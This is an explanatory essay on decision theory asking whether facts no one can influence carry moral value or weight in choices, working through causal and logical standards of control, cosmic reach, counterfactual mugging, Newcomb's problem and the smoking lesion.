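# Facts no one can influence: whether they have moral value and what weight to give them in a decision

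## The argument and the terms it needs

Many facts are beyond anyone's power to change. People starved in medieval famines, and no choice made today alters what they went through. Events are taking place in galaxies so distant that no signal from Earth will ever reach them. Some philosophers also include what happens in other possible worlds, meaning complete ways things might have been. Here, an uncontrollable fact is one that stays the same whichever available option a person chooses. Whether such facts have moral value, and how much weight they should carry in a decision, are questions for decision theory (the study of how to choose well), economics and ethics.

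One argument, if sound, would settle the question quickly. It arose in informal online discussion of decision theory, from a puzzle about thought experiments. Suppose a philosopher imagines a world with a moon made of cheese and asks what the people there ought to do. If you discovered that your own moon was made of cheese, you would have some reason to suspect that you lived in the imagined world. Should you try to improve that world, or the world of the philosopher who is imagining you?

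Your decision could improve the philosopher's world, odd as that sounds, because the philosopher reasons about what you would do and draws a lesson about how to act there. Many examples in ethics could work this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes how many debates centre on idealised cases in which people know exactly what their acts will bring about, such as a trolley that will certainly kill one person if it is turned and five if it is not. Real emergencies are rarely so certain. Someone who felt sure that pushing a heavy stranger in front of a train would save five others might therefore suspect that she was living in a philosophy example, and might hold back because of what the philosopher would learn from her. This is partly a joke, but people reason in a similar way when they ask what precedent an act sets and whether they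 would want others like them to follow the same rule.

The puzzle depends on how much weight each world should get. To the philosopher, the cheese world seems to deserve very little. Perhaps it does, because it is so far-fetched, or perhaps the philosopher finds it easy to dismiss only because nobody can influence it. The inhabitant of the cheese world has much the same difficulty influencing the philosopher's world, and even less idea how much weight to give it.

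The argument that grew out of this puzzle consists of three claims:

1. For the purpose of making decisions, the moral value of a fact one cannot control is meaningless, and so is its probability.
2. People are therefore tempted to give such facts arbitrary values, or values that contradict one another.
3. The first claim may fail where a person can control the probability or the value of a fact without controlling the fact itself.

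The third claim is a tentative reservation, but an important one. If a choice can change the probability of a fact without changing the fact itself, then the probability is relevant to the decision after all. The second claim is partly about what people feel tempted to do, which logic alone cannot establish, and the cheese moon only illustrates how the temptation might work. Suppose the philosopher gives the home world a weight of 0.99 and the cheese world 0.01, only because the cheese world is out of reach. An inhabitant of the cheese world who reasons the same way reverses the numbers. The two contradict each other if a weight is meant to measure how much a world matters, whoever assigns it, but they merely differ if it expresses how much each person happens to care. Any attempt to assign weights across a whole ensemble of universes risks the same contradiction.

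The first claim moves from value to probability, which look like different things, but the essay *Terminal and Instrumental Beliefs* offers a way to connect them. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, we can redescribe a belief in that 90 per cent as caring nine times as much about the futures in which it lands heads as about those in which it lands tails. Caring more about the heads futures means preferring a dollar paid on heads to a dollar paid on tails, not hoping for heads. If dollars stand in for value, someone who believes in the 90 per cent will be indifferent between $1 on heads and $9 on tails, because 0.9 × 1 equals 0.1 × 9. Someone who thinks the coin is fair, but multiplies the value of whatever happens after heads by nine, will be indifferent between the same two bets. If choices depend only on probability multiplied by value, then an argument that one of them is meaningless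 also casts doubt on the other.

### States, options and expected utility

The first claim is easier to understand with the standard account of choice under uncertainty. A state is a way the world might be. The states in a problem are mutually exclusive, and exactly one is true, but the person choosing does not know which. An option is something the person can do. Each option has an outcome in each state, and each outcome has a utility, a number that is higher the more reason there is to bring that outcome about. An option's expected utility is the sum, over all the states, of each state's probability times the utility of the option's outcome in that state. On this account, a person should choose an option with the highest expected utility.

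The philosopher Frank Jackson devised a well-known example in 1991. Jill is a physician whose patient, John, has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without completely curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy assigns a utility of 90 to the partial cure, 100 to the complete cure and −100 to John's death.

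| Option | B cures and C kills (probability 0.5) | C cures and B kills (probability 0.5) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Drug B | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| Drug C | −100 | 100 | 0 |

Jill should prescribe drug A, although she knows that one of the other drugs would do better.

The chemistry of drug B is an uncontrollable fact, since nothing Jill prescribes will change whether it is a cure or a poison. But the probability she gives to that fact matters to her decision. If *p* is the probability that B is the cure, the expected utility of drug B is 100*p* − 100(1 − *p*), or 200*p* − 100, which exceeds drug A's 90 once *p* exceeds 0.95. At a probability of 0.96, drug B scores 92, and Jill should switch to it. Taken at face value, then, the first claim is false. A fact that no one can change may still determine which option is best, because it determines what each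 option would lead to.

Decision theorists usually want states to be outside the person's control. The sure-thing principle, one of the axioms behind expected utility, concerns an event that the person cannot influence. If she ought to choose an option supposing that the event occurs, and ought to choose the same option supposing that it does not, then she ought to choose it. Without the condition about influence, the principle can lead to bad decisions. A householder might reason that taking care is wasted effort if the house is going to burn down, and also if it is not, so there is no point in taking care. This reasoning is wrong because taking care makes a fire less likely.

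In *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility*, Baccelli (2019) cites two theorists who state the requirement explicitly for Leonard Savage's 1954 framework, in which people choose among bets on states. James Joyce holds that the framework makes sense only when the probabilities of the states do not depend on the choice. Peter Wakker requires that the person have no influence on whether the events come true. Baccelli thinks the incompatibility is narrower than such remarks suggest, but nobody in that dispute thinks uncontrollable facts are irrelevant to a decision, since they form the columns of the decision table. The first claim must therefore be limited to a smaller class of facts, those that affect the options without changing any comparison between them.

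### Control and influence

"Control" also needs a definition, since in ordinary speech it can mean anything from deciding a matter outright to having a slight say in it. Baccelli borrows a distinction from the economists Jacques Drèze and Aldo Rustichini and illustrates it with a manager and three possible promotions.

The manager decides whether her own employee is promoted, so she can give that promotion any probability from 0 to 1. This is called control. A colleague decides whether to promote a second employee, and the probability is 1/2 if the manager says nothing. By recommending for or against the promotion, she can set its probability anywhere between, say, 1/4 and 3/4. This is called influence, because she can change the probability but only within a range narrower than 0 to 1. Someone she does not know decides on a third promotion, and she cannot change its probability at all. The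 definitions also apply to sets of events, over which a person may have full, partial or no control, and full, partial or no influence.

Only the stranger's decision is an uncontrollable fact for the manager in the sense defined at the start, because it stays the same whatever she does. She does not control her colleague's decision either, but she can raise its probability from 1/4 to 3/4, so it plainly belongs in her deliberations. Lacking control over a fact is therefore a weaker condition than being unable to influence it, and an argument that treats them as the same will exclude too many facts. Most of what people care about in politics or medicine falls between full control and no influence, since a single voter or nurse can shift the odds a little but cannot guarantee an outcome.

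It is also unclear whose view of what can be influenced should count. Baccelli observes that the manager's betting depends on what she thinks she can influence. If she wrongly believes that her colleague ignores her, she will treat that promotion as fixed. People can also disagree about what it takes for a choice to affect something. In *Controlling Constant Programs*, Vladimir Nesov (2010) considers a computer program that takes no input, so that its code completely determines its output. The problem of controlling such a program looks meaningless because there is no variable to adjust, and the argument about uncontrollable facts uses similar language. But suppose the program contains a copy of the procedure by which an agent decides, or another procedure known to give the same answer. The agent can then work out what the program would output given each decision it might make, and take those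 outputs into account when choosing. Nesov counts this as control. Someone who reserves the word for physical causation will not, and so will disagree with him about which facts are uncontrollable. The philosopher who reasons about the cheese world's inhabitant is in roughly the same position as that program, so it is hard to say at once whether the inhabitant can influence the philosopher's world. Anyone who claims that a fact is uncontrollable therefore has to specify a standard of control.

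### Three readings of "meaningless"

Even with the terms defined, "meaningless" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the others.

On the mildest reading, the value of the fact makes no difference to any choice. Suppose John had a miserable week before he came to see Jill, and we count it as −50 whatever she now prescribes. The expected utilities of the three drugs fall from 90, 0 and 0 to 40, −50 and −50. Drug A is still ahead by 90. Its lead would be the same if we counted the week as −5,000, so Jill does not need to find the right figure. We can test this reading by varying the number and checking whether the ranking of the options changes. We have to repeat the test for each decision, because a fact that makes no difference to one may matter to another. For example, if the bad week has left John too weak to tolerate drug A, it affects which drug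 is best.

On another reading, the value is meaningless if nobody could work it out from the person's choices, however many they observed. Economists call this a problem of identification. A person's probabilities and values are identified if their choices fit only one set of them, so identification fails if two different sets would produce the same choice in every case. This happens with the biased coin. One person thinks heads has a 90 per cent chance, while another thinks the coin is fair but cares nine times as much about what follows heads as about what follows tails. An observer cannot tell them apart from their bets alone. But the product of probability and concern still determines every bet, so a quantity can affect a choice even when it cannot be recovered from choices.

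The manager's case shows another way identification can fail. She could be offered a bet that pays $100 if her own employee gets the promotion, or one that pays $100 if he does not. Leaving aside any other stake she has in the matter, she will value either bet at the full $100, because she can guarantee the payout by promoting him or refusing to. An observer who doesn't know about her authority will learn very little about how likely she thought the promotion was before anyone offered her a bet. Control over an event can thus obscure a probability, much as lack of control can. Baccelli's paper is mainly about how far influence over events helps an observer separate beliefs from values.

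The boldest reading is that there is no such value, so the famine was neither bad nor good, or at least there is no truth about how bad it was. Establishing this takes an argument about what value is, which no table of utilities or series of bets can supply, and much depends on what one means by "value". Decision theorists commonly introduce utility through a representation theorem, a proof that if a pattern of choices or permissions meets certain conditions, then there are numbers whose expectation it maximises. Utilities in this sense are whatever numbers play the required part in the formula. Someone who recognises no other kind of value may readily infer that if a number makes no difference to any choice, there is no such number. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the utility of an outcome need not represent its goodness. Someone who thinks that suffering is bad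 in itself, apart from any formula for choosing, can accept that the badness of the famine makes no difference to any decision still open to anyone and still think that the famine was bad.

The strength of the second claim depends largely on which reading is meant. If facts no one can influence have no value, assigning them an arbitrary number is not a mistake, because there is no value to get wrong. If they have a value that choices cannot reveal, the number may be badly wrong, and no bet will ever expose the error. If their value is only irrelevant to the current decision, the number is harmless until a later decision depends on it, and by then the person may be used to it.

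### Value and responsibility

The argument gains some undeserved plausibility from the familiar role of control in ethics. Many people accept the Control Principle, which holds that people are open to moral assessment only for what depends on factors they can control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* illustrates the principle's appeal with a case of two drivers. We might expect the two to react differently, yet neither seems to deserve a worse moral assessment than the other. But in countless everyday cases, what we assess people for does seem to depend on factors beyond their control. Thomas Nagel called it "moral luck" when a significant part of what someone does depends on such factors and we still judge the person for it.

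That dispute is about whether people deserve praise or blame, which leaves open how good or bad the event itself was. If a driver's brakes fail through no fault of hers and a child dies, we may clear her completely, but the death is just as terrible. Nobody alive today is to blame for a medieval famine, but that doesn't imply that the famine did not matter.

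## Which facts a choice can change

Someone facing a decision can start by sorting the facts into those the choice can change and those it cannot, but the result depends on the standard of control. Causal decision theory, which rates an option by what it brings about, uses a causal standard, under which a choice can change only what it can affect through a physical chain of events. Other decision theorists use a logical standard, under which a choice can also change anything that follows logically from the fact that a certain way of deciding gives a certain answer. Under either standard, a choice made today cannot change a medieval famine, but under the logical standard it could change the output of a computer in a galaxy that no signal will ever reach, if that computer decides in the same way.

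### Causal reach

On the causal standard, the whole past is fixed. Much of the present and future is fixed too, because nothing travels faster than light. If a star 1,000 light years away explodes today, nothing anyone on Earth does now can affect what happens there for the next 1,000 years. Physicists use the term "future light cone" for the set of events that a signal sent from here and now could reach. A choice made here and now cannot causally affect anything outside that cone.

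Some places are so far away that no choice made today can ever affect them. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so even light sent from Earth now will never reach them. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) puts the limit at 16.5 billion light years, based on the present distances of galaxies. He calls the region within this limit the affectable universe and estimates that it contains about 20 billion galaxies.

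The observable universe, from which light has had time to reach us, has a radius of 46.4 billion light years, much larger than the 16.5 billion light year radius of the region we can affect. Light that was released at the Big Bang and is passing Earth now has covered the first distance and can still cover the second, so the furthest it can ever get is 62.9 billion light years (after rounding). Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so the region we can affect has about 4.5 per cent of the volume of the observable universe (16.5/46.4 cubed is about 0.045). This agrees with Ord's statement that we could ever affect less than 5 per cent of the galaxies we can now observe.

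We could affect some galaxies that are receding from us faster than light, which are those more than about 14.4 billion light years away. When we send out a ray of light, the space behind it expands and carries it away from us faster and faster, so it sometimes catches up with a galaxy beyond that distance. Many writers have wrongly concluded that we could never affect any of these galaxies.

The figure of 16.5 billion light years is an upper limit. Spacecraft that averaged a tenth of the speed of light could reach a tenth of the distance, and so about a thousandth of the matter. We also can't affect everything that happens inside the limit. We could affect a galaxy 10 billion light years away, but not any suffering there today, because only the galaxy's distant future lies in our light cone. About three galaxies pass out of reach each year, so a fact that a choice could change this year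 may be impossible to change next year. In roughly 150 billion years, our descendants will be able to affect only the 55 or so galaxies of our Local Group.

All these figures depend on an assumption about dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration. Ord follows the standard model of cosmology, in which the density of dark energy never changes. In that model *w*, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density, is exactly −1. For any constant value between −1 and −1/3, expansion continues to accelerate and we can affect only a finite number of galaxies. If *w* is above −1/3, there is no such limit.

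Recent measurements suggest that dark energy may not be constant, as the standard model assumes. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, describes signs that it is weakening in results from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, which is mapping almost 50 million galaxies. The astrophysicist Catherine Heymans finds the results convincing, while the cosmologist George Efstathiou is confident that the team has misinterpreted its data. Abbott, Adamow and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes*, combined that map with six years of data from the separate Dark Energy Survey and with measurements of the radiation left over from the Big Bang. They found that the combined data differ by 3.0 standard deviations from what constant dark energy would predict, and they call this a "weak preference" for dark energy that changes. If dark energy were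 constant, chance would produce a gap at least this large about once in 370 times.

Dark energy could weaken without removing the limit. The best estimate of *w* today in that analysis is −0.82, still far below −1/3, so the limit depends on how dark energy behaves in the future. In *Thawing quintessence and transient cosmic acceleration in light of DESI*, de Souza, Rodrigues and Alcaniz (2025) studied a model in which dark energy fades quickly. In their best fit, acceleration ends a little under 3 billion years from now, so a signal could eventually cross any distance. So far, the model fits the data about as well as the standard one does. A galaxy 30 billion light years away is therefore out of reach only if the expansion keeps accelerating, which is likely but not certain.

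### How an agent can settle the output of a fixed program

The logical standard is less familiar. Nesov's idea that an agent can control a program with no inputs is easiest to understand through a small example, using a method from Vladimir Slepnev's *What a reduction of “could” could look like*.

Take two programs, neither of which accepts any input. One is called *agent*, and it returns either 1 or 2. The other is called *world*. It runs *agent*, then returns 5 if the answer is 1 and 10 if the answer is 2. The number that *world* returns represents how well things turn out, so a higher number is better. Nothing here is random, and *agent* has access to the code of both programs. It works as follows:

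1. It searches, up to some maximum length, for proofs of statements of the form "if *agent* returns A, then *world* returns U".
2. It finds a proof that if *agent* returns 1, *world* returns 5, and another that if *agent* returns 2, *world* returns 10. Both follow from the code of *world*, without any need to work out what *agent* will actually return.
3. When the search ends, it picks the statement with the highest value of U, which is 10, and returns the matching A, which is 2.
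4. *World* runs *agent*, receives the answer 2 and returns 10.

*Controlling Constant Programs* argues that the agent can control the output of *world* even though *world* was always going to return 10, because a fixed output need not be one the agent can work out in advance. The agent usually cannot deduce the statement "*agent* returns 2" before it decides, but it can make the statement true by returning 2, and the output of *world* follows from that.

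The method works only if the agent does not know its own decision during the search. Suppose it proved early on that it would return 2. The statement "*agent* returns 1" would then be provably false, and in standard logic anything follows from a false statement. The agent could therefore prove that if it returns 1, *world* returns 1,000,000. Since this is more than 10, the agent would return 1, contradicting its earlier proof. So if its reasoning is consistent, the agent cannot learn its decision early enough to draw such conclusions.

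So far the causal standard could lead to the same conclusion, because *world* runs *agent* directly. The two standards lead to different conclusions if *world* instead runs *agent2*, a different program that someone else wrote and that always gives the same answer as *agent*. If *agent* can prove that the two answers match, it can still prove both conditional statements, and by returning 2 it still settles that *world* returns 10. If *world* and *agent2* run on a computer 30 billion light years away, and the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, that computer's output is an uncontrollable fact on the causal standard, but on the logical standard it depends on what *agent* decides here.

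Nesov calls this ambient control, because the agent exerts it from wherever a matching computation is. The idea grew out of Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, which left an unspecified "mathematical intuition module" to work out what follows from each decision. Slepnev's search for proofs is one way to do that. The method works with any definition of the world that is precise enough to reason from, not only a program. Many facts still remain outside the agent's control. If *world* returned 7 whatever *agent* did, the agent could prove the same outcome for both its options, and its decision wouldn't determine the result.

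One can accept this reasoning and still object to the word "control". Suppose a woman on Earth and a machine in the distant galaxy carry out the same computation. If she is a particular human body, the computation explains what she and the machine do, and she controls the machine no more than it controls her. If she is the computation itself, wherever it runs, her decision determines what both the body and the machine do. The two views predict the same outputs but differ on who or what is making the choice. The logical standard requires the second view, or something close to it.

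It also needs a reason to think that the answers match. *Agent* had a proof, but people have nothing comparable for anyone in another galaxy, and they usually have only some evidence that another person thinks as they do.

### The problem of false conditionals

In standard logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. Since *agent* returns 2, every statement that begins "if *agent* returns 1" is true, including the one with a payoff of 1,000,000. An agent that compares its options using such statements risks choosing based on one that is true only because its first half is false.

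Slepnev's argument that his agent avoids this is roughly as follows. If the agent could prove both that returning 1 gives 5 and that returning 1 gives 7, then returning 1 would imply a contradiction. A contradiction implies anything, so the agent could also prove that returning 1 gives 1,000,000. It would act on that statement and return 1. But because returning 1 implies a contradiction, actually returning 1 would make arithmetic inconsistent. If arithmetic is consistent, the agent therefore never finds both proofs. The argument assumes that the agent searches long enough to find the proof about 1,000,000.

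An agent that searches differently can go wrong, because some statements come true when a program proves them. In *AI cooperation in practice*, Slepnev (writing as Cousin it) describes a program that looks for a proof that it returns 1, and returns 1 if it finds such a proof. He concludes that it does return 1. A harmful statement can come true in the same way. For example, an agent might act on the first full comparison of its options that it proves, and might start by looking for a proof of this one: "if *agent* returns 1, *world* returns 5, and if *agent* returns 2, *world* returns 0."

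The second half misdescribes *world*, which would return 10 if the agent returned 2. But if the agent finds a proof of the comparison, it will return 1. *World* will then return 5, which makes the first half true, and the second half will be true because the agent has not returned 2. A proof of the comparison would therefore guarantee that the comparison is true, and the agent's own logic can prove this. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement itself. So the proof exists, and given enough time, the agent finds it and gets 5 when it could have had 10. Decision theorists call this the five-and-ten problem.

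One remedy is to check every proof up to a length limit before acting, as Slepnev's original agent does. The agent would then also find the simple proof that returning 2 gives 10. This would contradict the claim that returning 2 gives 0, so the argument from consistency would apply again. The remedy fails if *world* is so complicated that the proof of the correct statement is longer than the limit.

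In the discussion below his essay, Nesov suggests another remedy, which participants call the "chicken rule". If the agent ever proves that it will not take some action, it takes that action at once. According to the false comparison, returning 2 gives 0, but the code of *world* shows that returning 2 gives 10. Together these imply that the agent does not return 2. If the agent proved this, the rule would make it return 2, and its reasoning would be inconsistent. A consistent agent that checks the rule thoroughly enough will therefore never prove the false comparison.

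Both remedies concern proofs, but most reasoning uses probabilities. A comment beneath Slepnev's essay gives an example of why this matters. Let *world* return 1,000 if *agent* returns 1, and 5 otherwise. Suppose the agent relies on a source that assigns 99 per cent probability to both "if *agent* returns 1, *world* returns 1" and "if *agent* returns 2, *world* returns 5". The agent compares 1 with 5, returns 2 and gets 5, when returning 1 would have earned it 1,000. Both statements turn out to be true, the first because the agent did not return 1, so checking the source for accuracy would not have exposed the fault. Slepnev came to doubt that any such source could be proved to work without assumptions that real mathematical intuition doesn't satisfy.

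This difficulty is part of a wider problem about how agents can choose when they are part of the world they act on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts Alexei, who can act on his universe from outside and see what happens, with Emmy, who is part of hers. It is hard to say what "choosing" means for Emmy, and she is too small to hold an accurate and detailed model of the world that contains her. Human beings are in Emmy's position. This doesn't refute the logical standard, but it means nobody has a fully general account of what would follow from the options a person does not take.

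### Counterfactual mugging

In the examples so far, the distant computer really exists and returns a number. Nesov devised a harder case in 2009, called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor works out whether you would have paid on tails, and gives you $10,000 if you would have. The coin has landed tails, and the predictor, whom you will never meet again, explains all this and asks for the money.

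| Policy | Heads (probability 0.5) | Tails (probability 0.5) | Value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on tails | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse on tails | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Updateless decision theory picks the policy that is best across all possible worlds, judged before any observation, so it recommends paying. Nesov describes this kind of decision as unconditionally making a single conditional choice. The person chooses a plan that specifies what to do on each observation and doesn't revise it after observing something. If the predictor is right with probability *q*, the expected value before the toss is 5,000*q* − 50 for paying and 5,000(1 − *q*) for refusing. Paying is therefore better once *q* exceeds 0.505, so the predictor has to be only slightly better than chance.

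To conclude that you should pay the $100, updateless decision theory has to assume, in addition to logical control, that a world you know is not actual still counts, with the probability it had before the toss. Without that assumption, you could accept that the predictor's reasoning about you matches your own, so that your answer now determines what you would have received on heads, and still keep your $100 because the coin did not land heads.

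Opponents of paying reject this addition because the $10,000 does not exist anywhere. With the distant computer, a better number does appear in another galaxy, but on tails nobody in the actual world gains anything from your payment. Opponents can also say that paying seems attractive because, before the toss, you would have been wise to sign a contract that forced you to pay on tails. But you signed nothing, and a reason to want a disposition is not always a reason to act on it once it can no longer bring any benefit.

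Defenders of paying answer that someone who intends to refuse could never have collected on heads, because the predictor would have foreseen the refusal. An agent that could rewrite its own code before the toss would make itself pay, and defenders see little merit in a theory of choice that its own followers would want to abandon in advance. This is a good argument for becoming someone who pays, but the two sides dispute whether it also gives someone who has only just heard of the game, and knows the coin landed tails, a reason to pay.

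A further objection is that the best policy can depend on when you judge it. Just before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950. But suppose you judge it from an earlier time, when you were equally likely to meet this predictor or another one that rewards refusal. The other predictor gives $10,000 on heads to people who would refuse the first, and asks for nothing on tails. A policy of paying is then worth half of $4,950, or $2,475, and a policy of refusing is worth half of $5,000, or $2,500, so refusing is better by $25. The updateless recommendation therefore depends on the weight given to predictors that you now know you did not meet. A defender can reply that predictors who reward refusal are much less likely. That may be right, but it relies on probabilities from a state of knowledge you no longer have and may never have had.

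### Sorting the facts in a decision

The first step in sorting the facts in a decision is to list every fact that affects how an option would turn out and any other fact that someone wants to give weight to. Each entry needs a time and a place. "Suffering in that galaxy" is too vague, because a choice may be unable to affect suffering there today but able to affect suffering there in 20 billion years.

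Under the causal standard, whether a choice can change a fact depends on whether a signal that left now could arrive in time to make a difference. If that depends on unsettled physics, the condition should be written down. Under the logical standard, the test is whether the fact depends on something that reaches the same decision as you, such as a copy or an accurate predictor, and what evidence there is for the match. Each statement about what an option would lead to should be based on how the world works, because one that rests on an expectation about which option you will choose may be a false conditional.

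The last step is to flag the facts on which the standards disagree.

| Fact | Causal standard | Logical standard | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many people died in a medieval famine | Fixed | Fixed | |
| Whether the drug in a bottle is a poison | Fixed | Fixed | |
| How the predictor's coin landed | Fixed | Fixed | |
| Whether a galaxy 30 billion light years away ever receives our signal | Fixed if expansion keeps accelerating | The same | |
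| What a copy of your way of deciding returns in that galaxy | Fixed on the same condition | Depends on your choice | Yes |
| What an accurate predictor wrote about you yesterday | Fixed | Depends on your choice | Yes |
| What you would have received if the coin had landed heads | Fixed | Depends on your choice | Yes |

A fixed fact may still matter to the decision, as the poison does. The heads payment needs a second flag, because two people who accept the logical standard can still disagree about whether a world known not to be actual should count at all. Few everyday decisions will have any flags, since hardly anyone deals with accurate predictors or knows of a distant copy. When a decision does have one, it helps to work out the best option under each standard. If the same option is best under both, the dispute about control doesn't need to be settled first. In counterfactual mugging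 the best options differ, so a person has to take a side in that dispute before deciding whether to hand over the $100.

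## Changing a fact's probability without changing the fact

On the causal standard, a person cannot now change what an accurate predictor wrote yesterday, but her choice can still change how likely she should think each prediction is. Cases like this are the subject of the third claim in the argument about uncontrollable facts, which is that a person may be able to control a fact's probability without controlling the fact.

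Whether someone can change a fact's probability without changing the fact depends on what "probability" means. It can mean chance, a tendency in the world, such as a fair die's tendency to land on six one time in six. It can also mean credence, which is how confident someone is. Some writers use it for measure, a weight attached to a whole possible world.

### Chance

Someone who hides a weight in a die might raise the chance of a six from 1/6 to 1/2. If a six pays $60, loading the die raises the bet's expected value from $10 to $30, so the chance matters when she decides whether to do it. She still can't decide how the die lands, and this looks like the kind of case the third claim describes.

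But the roll is not an uncontrollable fact, because it might have been different if she had acted differently. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* shows why with two examples. In the first, you decline to buy lottery ticket 17, and 17 wins a truly random draw. If you had bought the ticket, 17 would still have won, because buying it would have had no effect on the draw. In the second, the lottery company owns two identical machines and uses machine X. If it had used machine Y, 17 might not have won, because the choice of machine is part of what led to the result. Loading a die is like switching machines. If the loaded die lands on six, we can't say that it would have landed on six without the loading, so the person who loaded it influenced the roll, though they didn't control it.

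Once an event is over, its chance can no longer change. On the usual view, after a die has landed, the chance of a six is either 0 or 1. The philosopher David Lewis used chances of this kind in his version of causal decision theory. Gallow explains in *Decision and foreknowledge* that Lewis in effect rates an option by the objective chances at the time of the choice, given that the person takes it. No option available today affects the present chance that a medieval famine happened.

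The third claim therefore fails if "probability" means chance. Anyone who can change the chance of an event has some influence over the event, and nobody can change the chance of an event that is already settled.

*Naturalizing Decision Theory* (Herrmann 2023) describes the view of Bruno de Finetti and Brian Skyrms that chance is a feature of our uncertainty rather than of the world. De Finetti proved that someone whose degrees of belief have a certain symmetry behaves as if she believed in chances and was unsure what they were. If they are right about chance, the loaded die is an example about credence.

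### Credence

Credence can guide a choice even when the facts are settled, as it did for Jill, who could not tell which drug was the poison. A credence like hers is easy to change without changing the fact. If a laboratory tested drug B, she would learn whether it was the cure, but the drug would stay the same.

In this sense the third claim is obviously true, but it doesn't show that you should choose an option because of how it changes your credences. The question of whether you should arises when the choice is itself evidence about something it does not cause.

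In an example from Gallow, you may take the box on the left or the box on the right. Both contain $100 if a predictor foresaw yesterday that you would take the left box, and $10 if the predictor foresaw that you would take the right box. You are certain that the prediction was accurate. As you lean towards the left box, you should become more confident that there is $100 in each, and as you lean towards the right box, you should become less confident. You control which box you take, and therefore what you can reasonably believe about the money, but you don't control how much money is in the boxes.

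Evidential decision theory calculates an option's expected utility using the probability of each state given that you take the option, so the left box is worth $100 and the right box $10. Causal decision theory also lets probabilities depend on the option, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that the dependence has to be causal, not merely evidential. On that theory, the two boxes are equally good because you will get the same amount from either, whatever they contain.

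Gallow thinks the left box seems better only because we confuse control over our beliefs with control over the world. Suppose you can see inside the boxes while a friend who follows evidential decision theory chooses between them. She values the left box $90 more than the right one, so she would pay up to $90 extra for it. Whether you see $100 in each box or $10 in each, she would be wasting her money, because she could get the same amount free by taking the right box.

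### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick introduced Newcomb's problem to philosophers in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box or both boxes. Yesterday a predictor forecast your choice, and whichever you choose, you are 99 per cent confident that she forecast it correctly. If she predicted that you would take only the opaque box, it contains the million. If she predicted that you would take both, it is empty. Taking only the opaque box therefore brings better news about what it contains, but costs you the $1,000 in the other box.

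| Option | The million is there | The opaque box is empty | Evidential value | Causal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 | 990,000 | 1,000,000*p* |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | 11,000 | 1,000,000*p* + 1,000 |

The evidential value of taking one box is 0.99 × 1,000,000, or 990,000. The value of taking both is 0.01 × 1,001,000 plus 0.99 × 1,000, or 11,000. With these prizes, taking one box has the higher evidential value whenever the predictor's reliability exceeds 50.05 per cent.

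In the last column, *p* is your credence that the million is there, before you take your own choice as evidence. Causal decision theory uses the same *p* for both options because neither affects the contents. Taking both boxes is therefore better by 1,000 whatever *p* is. This fits the first claim, that the probability of an uncontrollable fact makes no difference to the choice. In the evidential calculation, the probability of the million is 0.99 for one option and 0.01 for the other, so it does make a difference. Under both theories, your choice changes what you should believe about the box, but only under evidential decision theory is that a reason to choose one way or the other.

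People who favour one box can point out that if 100 people take one box and another 100 take both, about 99 of the first group leave with a million dollars, compared with about one of the second. People who favour both boxes reply that for most of the second group, the opaque box was already empty when they chose, so taking only that box would have left them with nothing. Both statements are true, because the first compares people who faced different boxes and the second compares the options of a single person. On the logical standard, however, the contents of the box do depend on your choice if the predictor ran the same computation that you use to decide.

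### Smoking and "managing the news"

Newcomb's predictor is hard to imagine, so critics of evidential decision theory often use a medical example instead. It goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher, who suggested that a gene might explain why smokers are more likely to get cancer. *Rational Decision Theory (1983)* lists Fisher's smoking gene alongside Newcomb's problem among the well-known "causal counterexamples" to theories like that of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who developed evidential decision theory. In a common version, the cause is a brain lesion. The lesion causes cancer and also makes people more likely to smoke, but smoking itself is harmless. (In reality, smoking does cause cancer.)

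Suppose that smoking gives someone pleasure worth 10, that cancer is worth −1,000, and that people get cancer if and only if they have the lesion. Suppose also that 80 per cent of smokers have the lesion and 20 per cent of non-smokers do. The evidential value of smoking is 10 − 800, or −790, and the value of not smoking is −200. Evidential decision theory therefore seems to recommend giving up. But smoking is better by 10 whether or not she has the lesion, because giving up would take away the pleasure without changing her health.

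In *Causal decision theory* (1988, first published in 1981), Lewis criticizes the noncausal theory for recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news". He means that a person would act to get good news about something she can't control, like someone who avoids the doctor's office because people in waiting rooms tend to be ill. Allan Gibbard and William Harper proposed instead considering what would happen if she took each option. Whether she has the lesion is the same whether we imagine her smoking or giving up, so her credence that she has it does not affect the comparison.

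Some news about uncontrollable facts is relevant even to a causal theorist. In *The causal decision theorist's guide to managing the news*, Gallow distinguishes news that the world is good from news that an act can improve it. Suppose the predictor puts $100 in the left box and nothing in the right if she expects you to take the left, and $10 in the right box and nothing in the left if she expects you to take the right. Choosing the left box is then evidence that it will get you $100 more than the right box would. In the earlier example, where both boxes contained the same amount, choosing the left one was only evidence that you were lucky. Gallow thinks that news that an act can improve the world can be a reason to perform it, but that good news about the world is not.

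### The evidential replies

Ellery Eells and Huw Price defended evidential decision theory by arguing that a person often has the relevant evidence before she chooses. Suppose the lesion leads people to smoke only by giving them a craving. Someone who feels the craving already has evidence that she has the lesion. If 90 per cent of people with the craving have the lesion, whether or not they go on to smoke, then smoking is worth 10 − 900, or −890, to her, and giving up is worth −900. The evidential theory now recommends smoking as well, by the same margin of 10. The 80 and 20 per cent figures were misleading because they mixed people who have the craving with people who don't.

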